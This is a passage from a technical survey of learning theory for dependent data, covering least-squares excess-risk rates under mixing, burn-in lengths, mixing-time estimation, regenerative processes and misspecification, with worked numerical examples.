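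Dependence therefore makes the worst case about 50 times worse. A longer trajectory doesn't remove this factor, because the class always contains an interval small enough for the trajectory to miss. If the class had a smallest interval, a long enough trajectory would visit it often enough for the factor to disappear. That interval's probability would also determine C, which would be finite for α = 2.

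### Classes and systems that qualify

On a finite state space where every state has probability at least μ at every time, any function class satisfies the condition with α = 2 and C = 1/μ. If the rarest state has probability 0.0001, C may have to be 10,000, but C appears only in the exponential term. A finite class of functions also satisfies the condition with α = 2 if its fourth moments are finite.

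**Bounded functions with slightly better moments.** Suppose that for some ε between 0 and 2, every g satisfies E|g|^(2+ε) ≤ c(E[g²])^(1+ε/2), with averages taken over the trajectory. Since |g| ≤ B, g⁴ is at most B^(2−ε)|g|^(2+ε), so the class is hypercontractive with α = 1 + ε/2. Any positive ε gives α > 1, which is enough for a parametric class on a geometrically φ-mixing process to keep the independent-data rate.

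Infinite-dimensional classes, such as ellipsoids in function space, can also qualify. These ellipsoids contain functions g = Σθ_jφ_j, where the φ_j are orthonormal basis functions (not mixing coefficients) and the allowed size of θ_j shrinks exponentially with j. Very smooth kernels give such classes. The first m terms approximate these functions to within r, with m of order log(1/r).

If no basis function exceeds b₀ in absolute value, the square of an m-term function is at most b₀²m times the average of that square. The function's fourth moment is therefore at most b₀²m times the square of its second moment, so C grows only like a power of log(1/r). This bound is enough because the theorem requires hypercontractivity only for the N(r) approximating functions. The input distribution must stay within a constant factor of the distribution for which the basis is orthonormal. The excess risk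 is then of order 1/T up to logarithmic factors.

For stable linear systems, Ziemann and Tu recover an excess risk of order σ²d²/T when the noise has variance σ² in every direction, where d² is the number of entries in the matrix A. Methods designed for linear systems give more precise results here than their general theorem and also cover systems at the edge of stability.

**Generalised linear dynamics.** These are nonlinear systems of the form

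X_{t+1} = ψ(AX_t) + HV_t,

where ψ is a known function that acts on each coordinate separately and V_t is standard Gaussian noise. Ziemann and Tu assume that H is invertible, so that noise reaches every direction at every step. They also assume that ψ(0) = 0, that the slope of ψ stays between some ζ > 0 and 1, and that a weighted sum of the squared coordinates shrinks by a factor ρ < 1 at each step without noise.

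The excess risk is then of order ‖H‖²d²/T times the logarithm of the largest of several quantities, including T and 1/(1 − ρ). The theorem applies only when T is much larger than 1/(1 − ρ), so slow mixing doesn't increase this logarithm. The bound is still larger than the best rate for independent data by a factor of about log T.

To bound S for these systems, Ziemann and Tu compare two copies of the system that start at different points but receive the same noise, so the copies move closer at every step. Once the copies are close, the Gaussian noise in the next step makes their distributions nearly the same. With a = 0.9 and unit noise in one dimension, two copies that start 10 apart are at most 0.018 apart after 60 steps. One step later, their distributions differ by at most 0.008 in total variation.

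The lower limit ζ on the slope excludes functions with flat parts, such as max(x, 0), which neural networks often use. On a flat part, different matrices can give the same prediction, which makes A hard to recover. It is an open question whether accurate prediction also needs the lower limit.

### Adding physical knowledge

Smooth classes with q > 0 have rates slower than 1/T even for independent data. *Physics-informed learning under mixing* shows that the rate can improve when least squares includes a penalty on functions that violate a known physical law, such as a differential equation. If the true function obeys the law, a heavy penalty greatly narrows the set of plausible functions without introducing bias.

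Without such knowledge, the rate for functions of d variables with Sobolev smoothness s (roughly, s derivatives) is T^(−2s/(2s+d)). For d = 1 and s = 2, this is T^(−4/5), or 0.00063 for 10,000 observations, ignoring constant factors. If the law leaves only a few constants unknown, the problem is effectively parametric and the rate is 1/T, or 0.0001. By the theorem, a correct law improves the Sobolev rate to the faster rate that is optimal for independent data, after a burn-in. This supports the second claim, but the improvement in the exponent comes from the physics and would also occur with independent data.

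### Kernel least squares

Kachaiev and colleagues study a different estimator for nonlinear dynamics. They map each state x to a list of features Φ(x), which may be infinite, and choose weights w to minimise

(1/T) Σ (X_{t+1} − ⟨w, Φ(X_t)⟩)² + λ‖w‖².

Assume that the features have norm at most 1 and that the true function is ⟨w*, Φ(x)⟩. From every starting state, the distribution after t steps must be within Kρ^t of the stationary one in total variation, with ρ < 1. If λ is large enough, the excess risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to factors that don't depend on mixing, at most

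(K/(1 − ρ))² · [log(1/δ)/(λT) + 1/(λT²)] + λ‖w*‖².

The 1/(λT²) boundary term comes from cutting off a martingale at the ends of the trajectory. It is too small to affect the rate, and Kachaiev and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could remove it. Choosing λ of order 1/√T gives an excess risk of order 1/√T, which matches the optimal rate for independent data under analogous assumptions. The rate is slower than 1/T because the assumptions allow infinitely many features and limit only the norm of w*.

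The factor (K/(1 − ρ))² multiplies the leading term, so the result supports only the first claim. This factor can be very large. For example, if the next state is 3 · sign(X_t) plus Gaussian noise with variance 1, the process keeps its sign for about 740 steps on average and 1/(1 − ρ) is about 370, so the factor is about 137,000.

Kachaiev and colleagues doubt that the square is necessary and expect a single power of 1/(1 − ρ). In their proof, the factor comes from a two-sided bound on the empirical covariance of the features, and the noise itself contributes a term without it. A different decomposition keeps the two effects apart. Let Σ be the stationary covariance of the features, Σ̂ their empirical covariance and ξ = (1/T) ΣΦ(X_t)W_t. Then the estimate ŵ satisfies

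ŵ − w* = −λ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹w* + (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ξ.

If Σ̂ is within λ of Σ in operator norm, the excess risk is at most 2λ‖w*‖² + 2‖ξ‖²/λ. Because ξ is an average of martingale differences, the expected value of ‖ξ‖² is at most σ²/T, however slowly the process mixes. The estimation term 2‖ξ‖²/λ is therefore of order σ²/(λT), with no factor of K/(1 − ρ).

Mixing still affects how small λ can be. The theorem requires λ to be at least about (8K/(1 − ρ))√(2log(6/δ)/T). At that value, the bound on the excess risk contains a single power of K/(1 − ρ), as Kachaiev and colleagues expect. For the process above, with a million observations and δ = 0.05, λ must be at least 9, which shrinks the fitted function by a factor of ten or more because the features have norm at most 1.

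Ordinary least squares does much better on the same process if sign(x) is the only feature. The feature's square is always 1, so the error in the weight equals the average of sign(X_t)W_t. This average has variance 1/T for every T, so the expected excess risk is also 1/T. The kernel theorem covers far more general features, but in this case almost all of its mixing penalty comes from the method of proof.

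Kachaiev and colleagues extend their approach to Koopman operators. The Koopman operator of a system turns any function of the state into its expected value one step later. In the scalar system X_{t+1} = aX_t + W_t, for example, it turns x into ax and x² into a²x² + σ². They estimate the operator by least squares, predicting the features of the next state from those of the present one. Under the same ergodicity assumption, they bound the error in operator norm, which limits the error for all functions of a given norm at once.

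### Systems that switch between modes

Wang and Tyagi (2026), in *Learning switched non-linear dynamical systems from a single trajectory*, let the dynamics change from step to step. Each step follows one of several modes, drawn independently of the past with probability p_i for mode i, and the learner observes the mode. The learner uses least squares to fit a separate function to the steps taken in each mode.

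A mode that occurs 2% of the time supplies about 2,000 observations in a trajectory of 100,000 steps. The effective sample size is therefore Tp_i, which would also be true if all the inputs were independent. For functions of d variables with β > d/2 derivatives, the excess risk in mode i is, up to logarithms, of order

(S/(Tp_i))^(2β/(2β+d)),

and for stable linear modes it is of order d²S/(Tp_i). Here S measures the dependence of the states and modes together.

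Wang and Tyagi point out that for a single mode and constant S, their rate for smooth functions has the same exponent as Ziemann and Tu's. But a constant S can still be large. With d = 2, β = 2 and 2,000 observations of a mode, the formula gives 0.006 for S = 1 and 0.33 for S = 380. This is the same loss as at α = 1 and has the same cause, since Wang and Tyagi don't assume hypercontractivity. Their result therefore supports the first claim but not the second.

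Wang and Tyagi also replace the assumption of bounded states with a drift condition, which keeps the state within a radius of order √(log T) with high probability. But this condition doesn't keep S small. A linear system with Gaussian noise satisfies it if the system's matrices have norm below one, yet φ(k) = 1 at every lag, so S is of order T² and the bound is vacuous. Truncating the noise, as Ziemann and Tu do, could avoid this. The general theorem from which Wang and Tyagi derive both rates also contains a term of order 1/√(Tp_i), which is larger than either rate. The rates therefore seem to need a sharper version of that theorem.

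### Bounds based on nearby observations

*Generalization for slowly mixing processes* uses the loss at every observed point instead of the average training loss. If a predictor's loss is small at all of these points and can't change quickly between nearby points, it should also be small near any point the trajectory has visited.

Suppose the data lie in a space of diameter 1, and consider all losses f between 0 and 1 that change by at most the distance between two points. For any chosen lag k, with probability at least 1 − δ, all of them satisfy

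E[f(X)] ≤ max f(X_i) + (2/(T − k)) Σ dist_t + φ(k) + e · log(1/δ)/(T − k),

where dist_t is the distance from X_t to the nearest observation at least k steps earlier, and the sum runs from t = k + 1 to T. The lag appears only through T − k and φ(k), so the explicit cost of slow mixing is additive.

With 100,000 observations from the sticky process, δ = 0.05 and k = 500, the last two terms total 0.00013. If the largest training loss is zero, the whole bound is about 0.004, compared with 0.139 from blocking for a single predictor. Most of the 0.004 comes from the distance term, because the 1,980 separate draws cover the interval less densely than 100,000 would. With independent inputs, the distance term would be about 0.0001, so dependence makes it about thirty times larger. According to the paper, this term grows in proportion to τ/T in the worst case. It also shrinks slowly for high-dimensional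 data, where the nearest earlier observation is usually far away.

The bound is also unsuitable for noisy regression because it uses the largest training loss. Among 10,000 Gaussian residuals with variance σ², the largest square is typically around 15σ², while the average is σ². The method can exclude a few outliers but not noise in every observation, so it doesn't establish the second claim for least squares with noisy targets.

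The new bound's advantage is largest for processes that mix slowly but revisit the same states quickly. For example, suppose a process on a cycle of N = 100 states moves to the next state with probability 0.999 and otherwise jumps to a random one. Its mixing time τ is about 1,400 steps, because only the jumps randomize its position, but a full tour of the cycle usually takes 100 steps. With T = 1,000,000 observations and predictors that fit the training data exactly, conventional bounds are of order τN/T, or 0.14. The new bound is of order N/(T − k), or 0.0001 with k = 10,000.

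The difference between mixing and returning also matters for least squares. If the jumps never happen, the cycle is deterministic and does not mix, so S is of order T² and the theorem by Ziemann and Tu gives no useful bound. But when T is a multiple of N, the process visits every state exactly T/N times in T steps. If the targets have independent noise and the model has a free value for each state, least squares averages T/N noisy observations per state. Its expected excess risk is exactly σ²N/T, so even the third claim holds in this case, without any mixing.

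## How long must the trajectory be before the rate applies?

Some burn-in is unavoidable because a trajectory can miss part of the input space for a long time, and no estimator can learn about a region that the data have not yet reached.

### A direction that the data never reach

Bresler and colleagues turn this observation into a lower bound for linear regression. Their inputs have length at most one, and the condition number κ is one divided by the smallest mean square of the input along any direction. For every algorithm, there are problems with mixing time at most τ and condition number κ on which the expected excess risk is at least

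((κ − 1)/κ²) · (1 − C/(τκ))^T,

where C is a universal constant. The bound holds under any noise model, and even without noise. It stays near 1/κ until T is comparable to τκ, then decays exponentially.

The proof uses a Markov chain with a common state, where the input is (1, 0), and a rare state, where the input is (0, 1). Suppose the chain moves from the common state to the rare one with probability 0.0001 per step and back with probability 0.0099. In the long run it spends 1% of its time in the rare state, so κ = 100, and its mixing time is 137 steps. Let the true weight on the second coordinate be either 1 or −1.

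The two possible weights produce identical data until the chain first visits the rare state. A stationary trajectory of 10,000 steps has probability 0.36 of never visiting it. In that case, the squared error of any weight the algorithm outputs averages at least 1 over the two possibilities. Fresh data come from the rare state 1% of the time, so the expected excess risk is at least 0.36 × 0.01 = 0.0036, even if the targets contain no noise. The probability that 10,000 independent draws would miss the rare state is about 10⁻⁴⁴.

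With unit noise variance, the benchmark for two parameters is 2/T. The risk from missing the rare state stays above this benchmark until T reaches about 56,000 (about 410 mixing times). With independent draws, that risk never exceeds 2/T. The mixing time predicts the burn-in poorly here because it mostly reflects how quickly the chain leaves the rare state, while the chain takes 10,000 steps on average to enter it.

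If the noise is independent of the inputs, a burn-in of order τκ is also sufficient, up to logarithmic factors. Bresler and colleagues prove this for a modified version of stochastic gradient descent. However, the lower bound is for the worst chain with a given τ and κ. A linear system that receives new noise in every direction at every step can't leave any direction unexplored for that long.

### Sufficient lengths for dynamical systems

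Ziemann and Tu derive explicit burn-ins from their general theorem, in which mixing affects only an exponentially small term. The formulas simplify if the noise is equally strong in every direction and A is symmetric with spectral radius ρ. For linear systems, a sufficient length is then of order d²/(1 − ρ)⁴, up to logarithms. For generalised linear systems it is of order d⁴/(ζ⁴(1 − ρ²)⁶), where ζ is the smallest slope of the known function ψ. (Ziemann and Tu write 1 − ρ in the second formula too, but their ρ there is the factor by which a squared norm shrinks, which is the square of the spectral radius in this case.)

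The linear analysis by Simchowitz and colleagues requires a much shorter trajectory. For a rotation scaled by ρ, the usual stable-system rate applies once T exceeds a multiple of d/(1 − ρ), up to logarithmic factors. The linear formula of Ziemann and Tu also applies to scaled rotations, so the two results can be compared directly.

| Analysis | Order of the sufficient length | Growth from ρ = 0.9 to ρ = 0.99 |
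|---|---|---|
| Simchowitz and colleagues, scaled rotations | d/(1 − ρ) | 10 times |
| Ziemann and Tu, linear systems | d²/(1 − ρ)⁴ | 10,000 times |
| Ziemann and Tu, generalised linear systems | d⁴/(ζ⁴(1 − ρ²)⁶) | about 760,000 times |

For a linear system with d = 25 and ρ = 0.99, the condition from Simchowitz and colleagues requires 2,500 steps and the one from Ziemann and Tu requires 62.5 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantees differ somewhat, since the first bounds the error in A with high probability and the second bounds the expected excess risk. But that difference can hardly explain a factor of 25 million, so Ziemann and Tu's general bound is probably very loose for linear systems.

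The formula suggests where the excess comes from. One factor of 1/(1 − ρ)² comes from the dependence measure S. The other appears to come from the hypercontractivity constant, which the derivation bounds by comparing the state's largest possible variance in any direction with its smallest. In a scaled rotation these variances are equal, and the true constant is about 3 for any ρ. The dimension dependence is also loose. Ziemann and Tu say their d² is too large by a factor of d because the proof covers a whole ball of d × d matrices. They also expect a better analysis could remove the additional d² in the generalised linear case.

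In the scalar system, the relative variance of ΣX_t² falls to 0.1 after about 190 steps at a = 0.9 and about 1,990 steps at a = 0.99, which also suggests that the required trajectory length grows tenfold.

The general theorem is also loose for the two-state chain above. Its constants are C = 100 and S ≈ 79,000, so the exponential term takes about 1.5 billion steps to fall below 2/T, while the lower bound requires only 56,000 steps.

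Some long burn-ins may still be necessary. The full linear formula also gives a longer burn-in as the noise reaching the least excited direction gets weaker, and this noise can weaken exponentially fast in the chains that Tsiamis and Pappas studied.

### What happens in simulation

Ziemann and Tu simulated a generalised linear system with 25 coordinates. The function ψ was a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and halves negative ones, so ζ = 0.5. The matrix A was symmetric, with randomly chosen eigenvectors, twelve eigenvalues equal to ρ and thirteen equal to ρ/3. They tried ρ = 0.9 and 0.99, with a noise variance of 0.01 in each coordinate.

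To isolate the effect of dependence, they also built an independent data set of the same length. For each time t, they started a new run of the system and kept only its state at time t and a noisy observation of the next state. Each input then had the same distribution as the corresponding input in the trajectory, but the inputs were independent. Any fixed predictor therefore had the same risk under both schemes. They fitted A by numerical least squares on 20 training sets of each kind and measured the excess risk on 1,000 new trajectories.

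As the data sets grew, the ratio of the trajectory's excess risk to the independent baseline's approached one, more slowly for ρ = 0.99 than for ρ = 0.9. These results support the claim that slow mixing lengthens the burn-in without changing the eventual error.

Two values of ρ are too few to determine how fast the burn-in grows, but they make a 760,000-fold increase implausible. Each row of A has 25 coefficients, so the faster system needs at least about 25 steps. With a 760,000-fold increase, the slower system would need at least about 19 million steps, and the independent baseline at that length would have required simulating more than 10¹⁴ steps of the system.

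### Can a user tell that the burn-in is over?

The burn-in ensures that the training inputs represent fresh ones well enough, but this is hard to check from the training inputs alone. Before the two-state chain first visits its rare state, its trajectory is identical to one from a process that never leaves the common state, so no statistic computed from the data can distinguish the two processes.

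The mixing time of a finite Markov chain can be estimated from one trajectory, but the trajectory must be about as long as the burn-in. *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2017) studies reversible chains, which in the long run move from state i to state j as often as from j to i. It estimates the spectral gap γ, which is one minus the second-largest absolute eigenvalue of the transition matrix. If π is the probability of the rarest state, the mixing time lies between (1/γ − 1)·log 2 and (1/γ)·log(4/π).

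The basic estimator counts the observed transitions, builds a matrix from them and computes its eigenvalues. This is inaccurate for slowly mixing chains, because an error of 0.001 is serious when the gap is also 0.001. Hsu and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation on every second observation, then every fourth, and so on. Skipping observations widens the gap but leaves the absolute error about the same. Once the estimated gap exceeds 0.31, they convert it back to a gap for single steps.

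With this method, a trajectory of order 1/(πγ) is enough, up to logarithms. In the two-state example both π and γ are 0.01, so 1/(πγ) is 10,000, close to τκ = 13,700. The rare state causes the difficulty in both problems. Hsu and colleagues also prove that every estimator needs a trajectory long enough to reach the rare states. For any estimator of the gap that uses at most 2,500 steps, there is a two-state chain, with a rarer state of probability at least 0.0001, on which the estimate is wrong by at least 1/8 with probability at least 3/8, even though the chain's gap is at least 1/2.

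Hsu and colleagues also construct confidence intervals for the mixing time that use only the observed trajectory and shrink at a rate of roughly 1/√T. A user can therefore keep collecting data until the interval is narrow enough. *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains* (2019) derives intervals for chains that need not be reversible, using a related quantity called the pseudo-spectral gap. The intervals in *Empirical and Instance-Dependent Estimation of Markov Chain and Mixing Time* (2019) can be undefined for short trajectories unless one smooths the transition counts.

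These methods all require a complete list of the states. If the trajectory hasn't visited the rare state, only a user who already knows that the state exists can tell that it is missing.

### Estimating mixing coefficients

For real-valued data, one can try to estimate the mixing coefficients instead. *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process* (Khaleghi and Lugosi, 2021) gives estimators of Σα(k) and Σβ(k) that converge to the correct values for every stationary ergodic process. If the sum is infinite, the estimate grows without limit. But convergence alone doesn't bound the estimation error after a given number of steps.

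Stronger assumptions do give error rates. *Estimating the Mixing Coefficients of Geometrically Ergodic Markov Processes* (Grünewälder and Khaleghi, 2024) gives estimators of individual coefficients β(k) with an expected error of order log(T)/√T when the state space is finite. For real-valued processes, the rate depends on the smoothness s of the densities, and is log(T)/T^(1/4) when s = 1.

Even the faster rate is too slow for blocking. In the earlier example with 100,000 observations and blocks of length 500, β(500) must be below about 0.00025 for the bound to hold at 95% confidence, but log(T)/√T is 0.036, over a hundred times larger. An estimated mixing time is more useful here, since for a Markov chain it limits the dependence at all longer lags.

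The theorem by Ziemann and Tu uses φ(k), which is harder to estimate because it takes the worst case over all past events, however rare. Khaleghi and Lugosi left open whether Σφ(k) could be estimated consistently. In *Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended ℓ₁-Sum of φ-Mixing Coefficients*, Yao (2026) proves that it can be for every real-valued stationary ergodic process. The estimator compares how often future events follow different past events. It ignores past events whose observed frequency is below a cutoff, which falls to zero as the trajectory grows.

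A finite Σφ(k) implies that φ(k) decays faster than 1/k, which is roughly the condition under which parametric classes keep the independent-data rate when α = 2. Yao's estimator can therefore indicate in the limit that the rate will eventually apply, but not when. It can also be too pessimistic. For a stable linear system with Gaussian noise, φ(k) equals 1 at every lag, so the estimate diverges even though least squares works well.

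### Using observed restarts

Some processes restart at recognisable times, so a user can measure dependence directly from the trajectory. *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence* (Banerjee and Alquier, 2026) divides the trajectory into regeneration cycles, which are independent and identically distributed. Observations within a cycle may depend on each other in any way.

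The process doesn't have to be a Markov chain. In one of the paper's examples, customers join a queue at random and each needs two time slots of service. The number of customers alone doesn't determine the distribution of what happens next, because the current customer may be halfway through service. But the process starts over each time the queue is empty.

The earlier sticky process also has regeneration cycles. It restarts whenever it draws a new value, and we can identify every restart from a change in value because the draws come from a continuous distribution. The mean cycle length is m = 50.5, so 100,000 steps contain about 1,980 independent cycles.

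For a fixed predictor with losses between 0 and 1, let R be its expected loss and R̂ its average loss over the completed cycles. Choose a length u in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|R − R̂| ≤ [3√(HL) + 2u(L + 1) + V + M·b(u)]/D.

- D is the total length of the completed cycles.
- H is the sum of the squared lengths of completed cycles no longer than u.
- V is the total length of completed cycles longer than u.
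- M is the number of completed cycles plus one.
- L is log(J/δ), where J grows only logarithmically with n/u and n is the length of the trajectory.
- b(u) is the expected length of a cycle, counting cycles of length u or less as zero.

The user can compute everything in the bound except b(u). For the sticky process with n = 100,000, u = 500 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.30, of which V and b(u) together contribute about 0.001. Blocking gave 0.139, but that bound was one-sided and used the exact mixing coefficients. Both bounds are well above the actual error. If the loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability and stays the same when the input repeats, R̂ is within about 0.031 of R in 95% of trajectories.

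The unknown term b(u) is another form of the problem of unseen states, since it depends on cycles that may be longer than any in the data. If the probability of a long cycle decays exponentially, a suitable u makes b(u) negligible. If the probability that a cycle exceeds t decays like t^(−1.5), b(u) can be as large as the rest of the bound, and the whole bound shrinks only as n^(−1/3). Without b(u), the user can compute the bound, but it doesn't guarantee the stated confidence for any particular n. The user can still ignore b(u) when choosing between predictors, because it is the same for all of them.

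The method also requires the user to observe the restarts. For a Markov chain with countably many states, returns to any chosen state can serve as restarts. For most continuous processes, the user has to construct artificial restarts, which requires knowing part of the transition distribution.

### Why the risk of a fixed predictor is harder to measure

Banerjee and Alquier prove that if cycle lengths don't vary too much, the best possible worst-case error in estimating the risk of a fixed predictor is of order √(m/n). The effective number of observations is therefore of order n/m.

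The lower bound uses cycles of exactly m steps. A single coin flip determines the loss for a whole cycle, so n steps provide only about n/m flips. No estimator can estimate the coin's bias more accurately than those flips allow, even when m is known. The bound is compatible with an excess risk of order 1/T for least squares, because estimating a predictor's risk and finding a good predictor are different problems.

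Suppose that Y_t = θX_t + W_t, where the inputs come from the sticky process with standard normal draws and the noise is independent and standard normal. A predictor with coefficient θ + h has loss

(W_t − hX_t)² = W_t² − 2hX_tW_t + h²X_t².

The first two terms are uncorrelated over time, so all n observations help average them out. The third term repeats whenever the input does. With h = 1 and 100,000 steps, the true risk is 2 and the average loss has a standard error of 0.045, compared with 0.009 for independent inputs. Almost all of the larger error comes from the third term.

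For the least-squares fit, h is of order 1/√T, so the third term is of order 1/T. Repeated inputs make the average of X_t² vary by about 4.5% between trajectories, which raises the expected excess risk only about 0.2% above 1/T = 0.00001. In Banerjee and Alquier's lower-bound example, by contrast, the targets repeat within each cycle, so the noise isn't a martingale difference and the 1/T result with a constant that doesn't depend on m doesn't apply.

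A test on held-out data can't confirm that the fit is this accurate, because the average of 100,000 losses has a standard error of 0.0045 even for the true coefficient.

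## What happens when the model class does not contain the truth?

If a model is misspecified, past observations may help predict its residuals. Least squares can still have an error of order 1/T, but the covariances between different times now enter the leading constant. Depending on their signs, they can make the error much larger than for independent data, leave it unchanged or reduce it.

### The sample mean as a regression

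The simplest example is the sample mean, which is the least-squares fit of a constant. For the stationary process X_{t+1} = aX_t + W_t, the best constant is zero, so the residual at time t is X_t, and its expected value given the past is aX_{t−1}. The excess risk is the squared error of the sample mean, and its expected value is about the long-run variance divided by T.

The earlier formula for the long-run variance simplifies to σ²/(1 − a)². The factor 1/(1 − a)² arises because a shock of size 1 adds 1 + a + a² + … = 1/(1 − a) to the sum of the states.

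At a = −0.5, a shock adds 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 − …, or 2/3, of its size to the sum of the states, because later states partly cancel it. The long-run variance is 0.44σ², while a single state has variance 1.33σ². The excess risk is therefore one third of what independent draws from the same distribution would give. At a = 0.5, it is three times what independent draws would give. The mixing coefficients don't distinguish these two cases, just as they don't distinguish a = 0.9 from a = −0.9.

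### Zero mean given the input, or given the past

The word "realizable" can be misleading here because Ziemann and colleagues, in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, call a problem realizable if the noise has mean zero given only the current input. Strong realizability requires the noise to have mean zero given the whole past as well as the current input, so a slowly varying disturbance that is independent of the inputs violates it.

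Violating strong realizability doesn't always increase the error. Suppose a shop flips a fair coin each day to set a high price (X_t = 1) or a low one (X_t = −1), and demand is θX_t + W_t, where W_t drifts slowly over many weeks. The past predicts W_t well, so strong realizability fails. But the error in the estimate of θ depends on the products X_tW_t, which are uncorrelated because the coin flips are independent of each other and of the W_t. The estimate therefore has variance σ²/T, where σ² is the variance of W_t, the same as if the W_t were independent. If the model had an intercept, its error would still depend on the long-run variance of W_t.

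If the noise doesn't have mean zero given the current input, correlated inputs alone can increase the error. This happens when one fits a straight line to a curved relationship. Let the inputs be a Gaussian autoregressive process with coefficient 0.9 and variance 1, and let

Y_t = θX_t + c(X_t² − 1) + ξ_t,

where the ξ_t are independent of everything else and have variance 1. The best linear predictor is θX_t, so the residual is W_t = c(X_t² − 1) + ξ_t. The long-run variance of X_tW_t is about 1 + 114c², compared with 1 + 10c² for independent inputs. With c = 0.1, the curvature accounts for only 2% of the residual variance, but it raises the excess risk from about 1/T to 2.1/T. If the inputs have coefficient 0.99 instead, the excess risk is about 13/T.

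### Two chains that produce the same data

No algorithm can avoid this kind of increase on every problem. Bresler and colleagues consider all linear regressions on Markov chains with d parameters, residual variance σ² and mixing time at most τ. If T is at least a constant times d²τσ², then for every algorithm there is a problem on which the expected excess risk is at least

cτσ²d/T,

where c is a universal constant. An algorithm that uses only one observation in every τ log T achieves this order up to a logarithm, so the lower bound is nearly the best possible.

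With one parameter, their construction is equivalent to the toy weather model. Let X_t be 1 on wet days and −1 on dry days. The target is 1 every day, and the prediction is wX_t. The squared error is (w − 1)² on wet days and (w + 1)² on dry days. The best w is therefore the probability of a wet day minus the probability of a dry one, so fitting w is equivalent to estimating how often it is wet.

The proof compares chains that are hard to tell apart but have different best predictors. In the original weather model, the weather changes with probability 0.05 each day, so half of all days are wet and the best weight is 0. If wet weather instead ends with probability 0.053, while dry weather still ends with probability 0.05, the best weight becomes −0.003/0.103, or about −0.029.

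A trajectory of 10,000 days contains about 250 wet spells. They last 20 days on average in the original model and 18.9 days in the altered one, but an average over 250 spells has a standard error of 1.2 days, so one can't reliably tell from the data which model produced them. One can simulate the two models together so that their trajectories are identical with probability about 0.6. When they are identical, an algorithm must output the same weight for both models, so its error is at least 0.0145 for one of them.

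The same argument gives the general rate:

1. If the weather changes with probability ε, there are about εT/2 wet spells. Relative changes in ε of order 1/√(εT) are too small to detect.
2. Changing the probability of leaving the wet state by a small percentage changes the best weight by about half that percentage divided by 100. The squared error in the weight is therefore of order 1/(εT), which is of order τ/T.
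3. With d parameters, Bresler and colleagues use 2d states, one for each coordinate direction and its opposite. For each coordinate, they vary the probability of leaving one of its two states. The chain spends only 1/(2d) of its time in each state, so the squared error in each weight grows to order τd/T. The excess risk is roughly the average of these squared errors, so it has the same order.

The targets in this construction contain no noise. A learner could know that the target is always 1 and still not know the best weight, because that weight depends on how often each input occurs. A misspecified model has to trade off errors at different inputs, and a slowly mixing trajectory gives little information about the input frequencies. If the model class contains the true function, that function is best at every input, so the frequencies don't affect which predictor is best.

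Bresler and colleagues find that the rate is σ²d/T, up to logarithms, when the noise is independent of the inputs. In the weather model, if the target is wX_t plus independent noise W_t with variance σ², the error in the least-squares weight is the average of X_tW_t, which has variance σ²/T. If the target is instead always 1, the error has variance of about 19/T.

### Bernstein's inequality on blocks

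The lower bound describes the worst chain with a given mixing time, but a particular process may be much easier to learn from. To take advantage of this, *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* applies Bernstein's inequality instead of Hoeffding's to the blocks, so the bound depends on the blocks' variance as well as their range.

Suppose the variables Z_1, …, Z_T have mean zero, the same distribution and absolute values of at most b. Suppose also that blocks of length k are independent of each other, with any dependence inside a block. Applying Bernstein's inequality to the block sums shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

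(1/T) ΣZ_t ≤ 2√(V_k log(1/δ)/T) + 4bk log(1/δ)/(3T),

where V_k is the variance of a block sum divided by k. If the Z_t are all independent, V_k is the variance of a single Z_t, and the square-root term is the same as without blocking. For dependent data, V_k approaches the long-run variance as k grows. The factor k appears explicitly only in the range term, which shrinks like 1/T.

For example, let Z_t be a loss minus its mean, where the loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Compare independent losses with losses from the sticky process, whose correlation over k steps is exp(−k/50). With blocks of length 1,000 and δ = 0.05, and ignoring the cost of treating the sticky blocks as independent, the bounds are:

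| Method and data | 100,000 observations | 10 million observations |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding on blocks, either process | 0.122 | 0.0122 |
| Bernstein on blocks, sticky process | 0.073 | 0.0055 |
| Bernstein on blocks, independent losses | 0.025 | 0.0007 |
| Bernstein without blocks, independent losses | 0.0055 | 0.0005 |

With 100,000 independent losses, most of the blocked Bernstein bound comes from the range term. With 10 million, the range term is smaller than the square-root term, so blocking makes the bound only slightly larger. At both lengths, Hoeffding's bound is about 32 times as large with blocks as without them.

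### Functions that are small everywhere

Learning requires a bound for every function close to the best predictor, and applying Bernstein's inequality to all of them at once can bring the factor k back. Let g be the difference between a function in the class and the best predictor, and let r be the root-mean-square size of g. The inequality must bound the average of W_t g(X_t). With d parameters, the square-root term is roughly r√(Vd/T), where V is the block variance after scaling g to size 1. For noise of order 1, the range term is roughly kBd/T if we know only that g is bounded by B.

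If we ignore V, fast rates come from values of r around √(d/T). For such r, the square-root term is about d/T, while the range term is kB times larger. Increasing T doesn't help because both terms shrink at the same rate.

Ziemann and colleagues solve this by requiring functions that are small on average to be small everywhere, or at least to have light tails. They call a class weakly sub-Gaussian if there are constants L ≥ 1 and η between 0 and 1 (with η > 0) such that every difference g between its functions, including differences shrunk towards the best predictor, satisfies

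‖g‖ ≤ L · (E[g²])^(η/2).

Here ‖g‖ is the largest value of m^(−1/p) · (E|g|^m)^(1/m) over all m ≥ 1, for some p between 2 and infinity. This norm is finite for variables with Gaussian tails when p = 2, and it equals the maximum of |g| when p = ∞. The range term is now proportional to kLr^η d/T, so it becomes smaller than the square-root term as r tends to zero.

Linear functions of Gaussian inputs satisfy the condition with η = 1, and so do finite classes with suitable tails. Bounded functions of d variables with s bounded derivatives satisfy it with p = ∞ and η = 2s/(2s + d), as long as the input density on a bounded, connected region with a regular boundary stays between two positive constants.

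The one-dimensional case with s = 1 shows where this exponent comes from. If the slope is at most 1, a bump of height h must be about h wide, so its mean square is of order h³. Its height is therefore of order (E[g²])^(1/3), which corresponds to η = 2/3. The condition fails for the earlier class of functions that are constant on intervals [0, 1/2], [0, 1/4], [0, 1/8] and so on, because such a function can have height 1 on an arbitrarily short interval.

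If p = ∞ and the data are stationary, weakly sub-Gaussian classes also satisfy the trajectory hypercontractivity condition of Ziemann and Tu with α = 1 + η, because E[g⁴] is at most E[g²] times the maximum of g². But hypercontractivity alone was enough for Ziemann and Tu only because they assumed martingale difference noise.

### The bound without realizability

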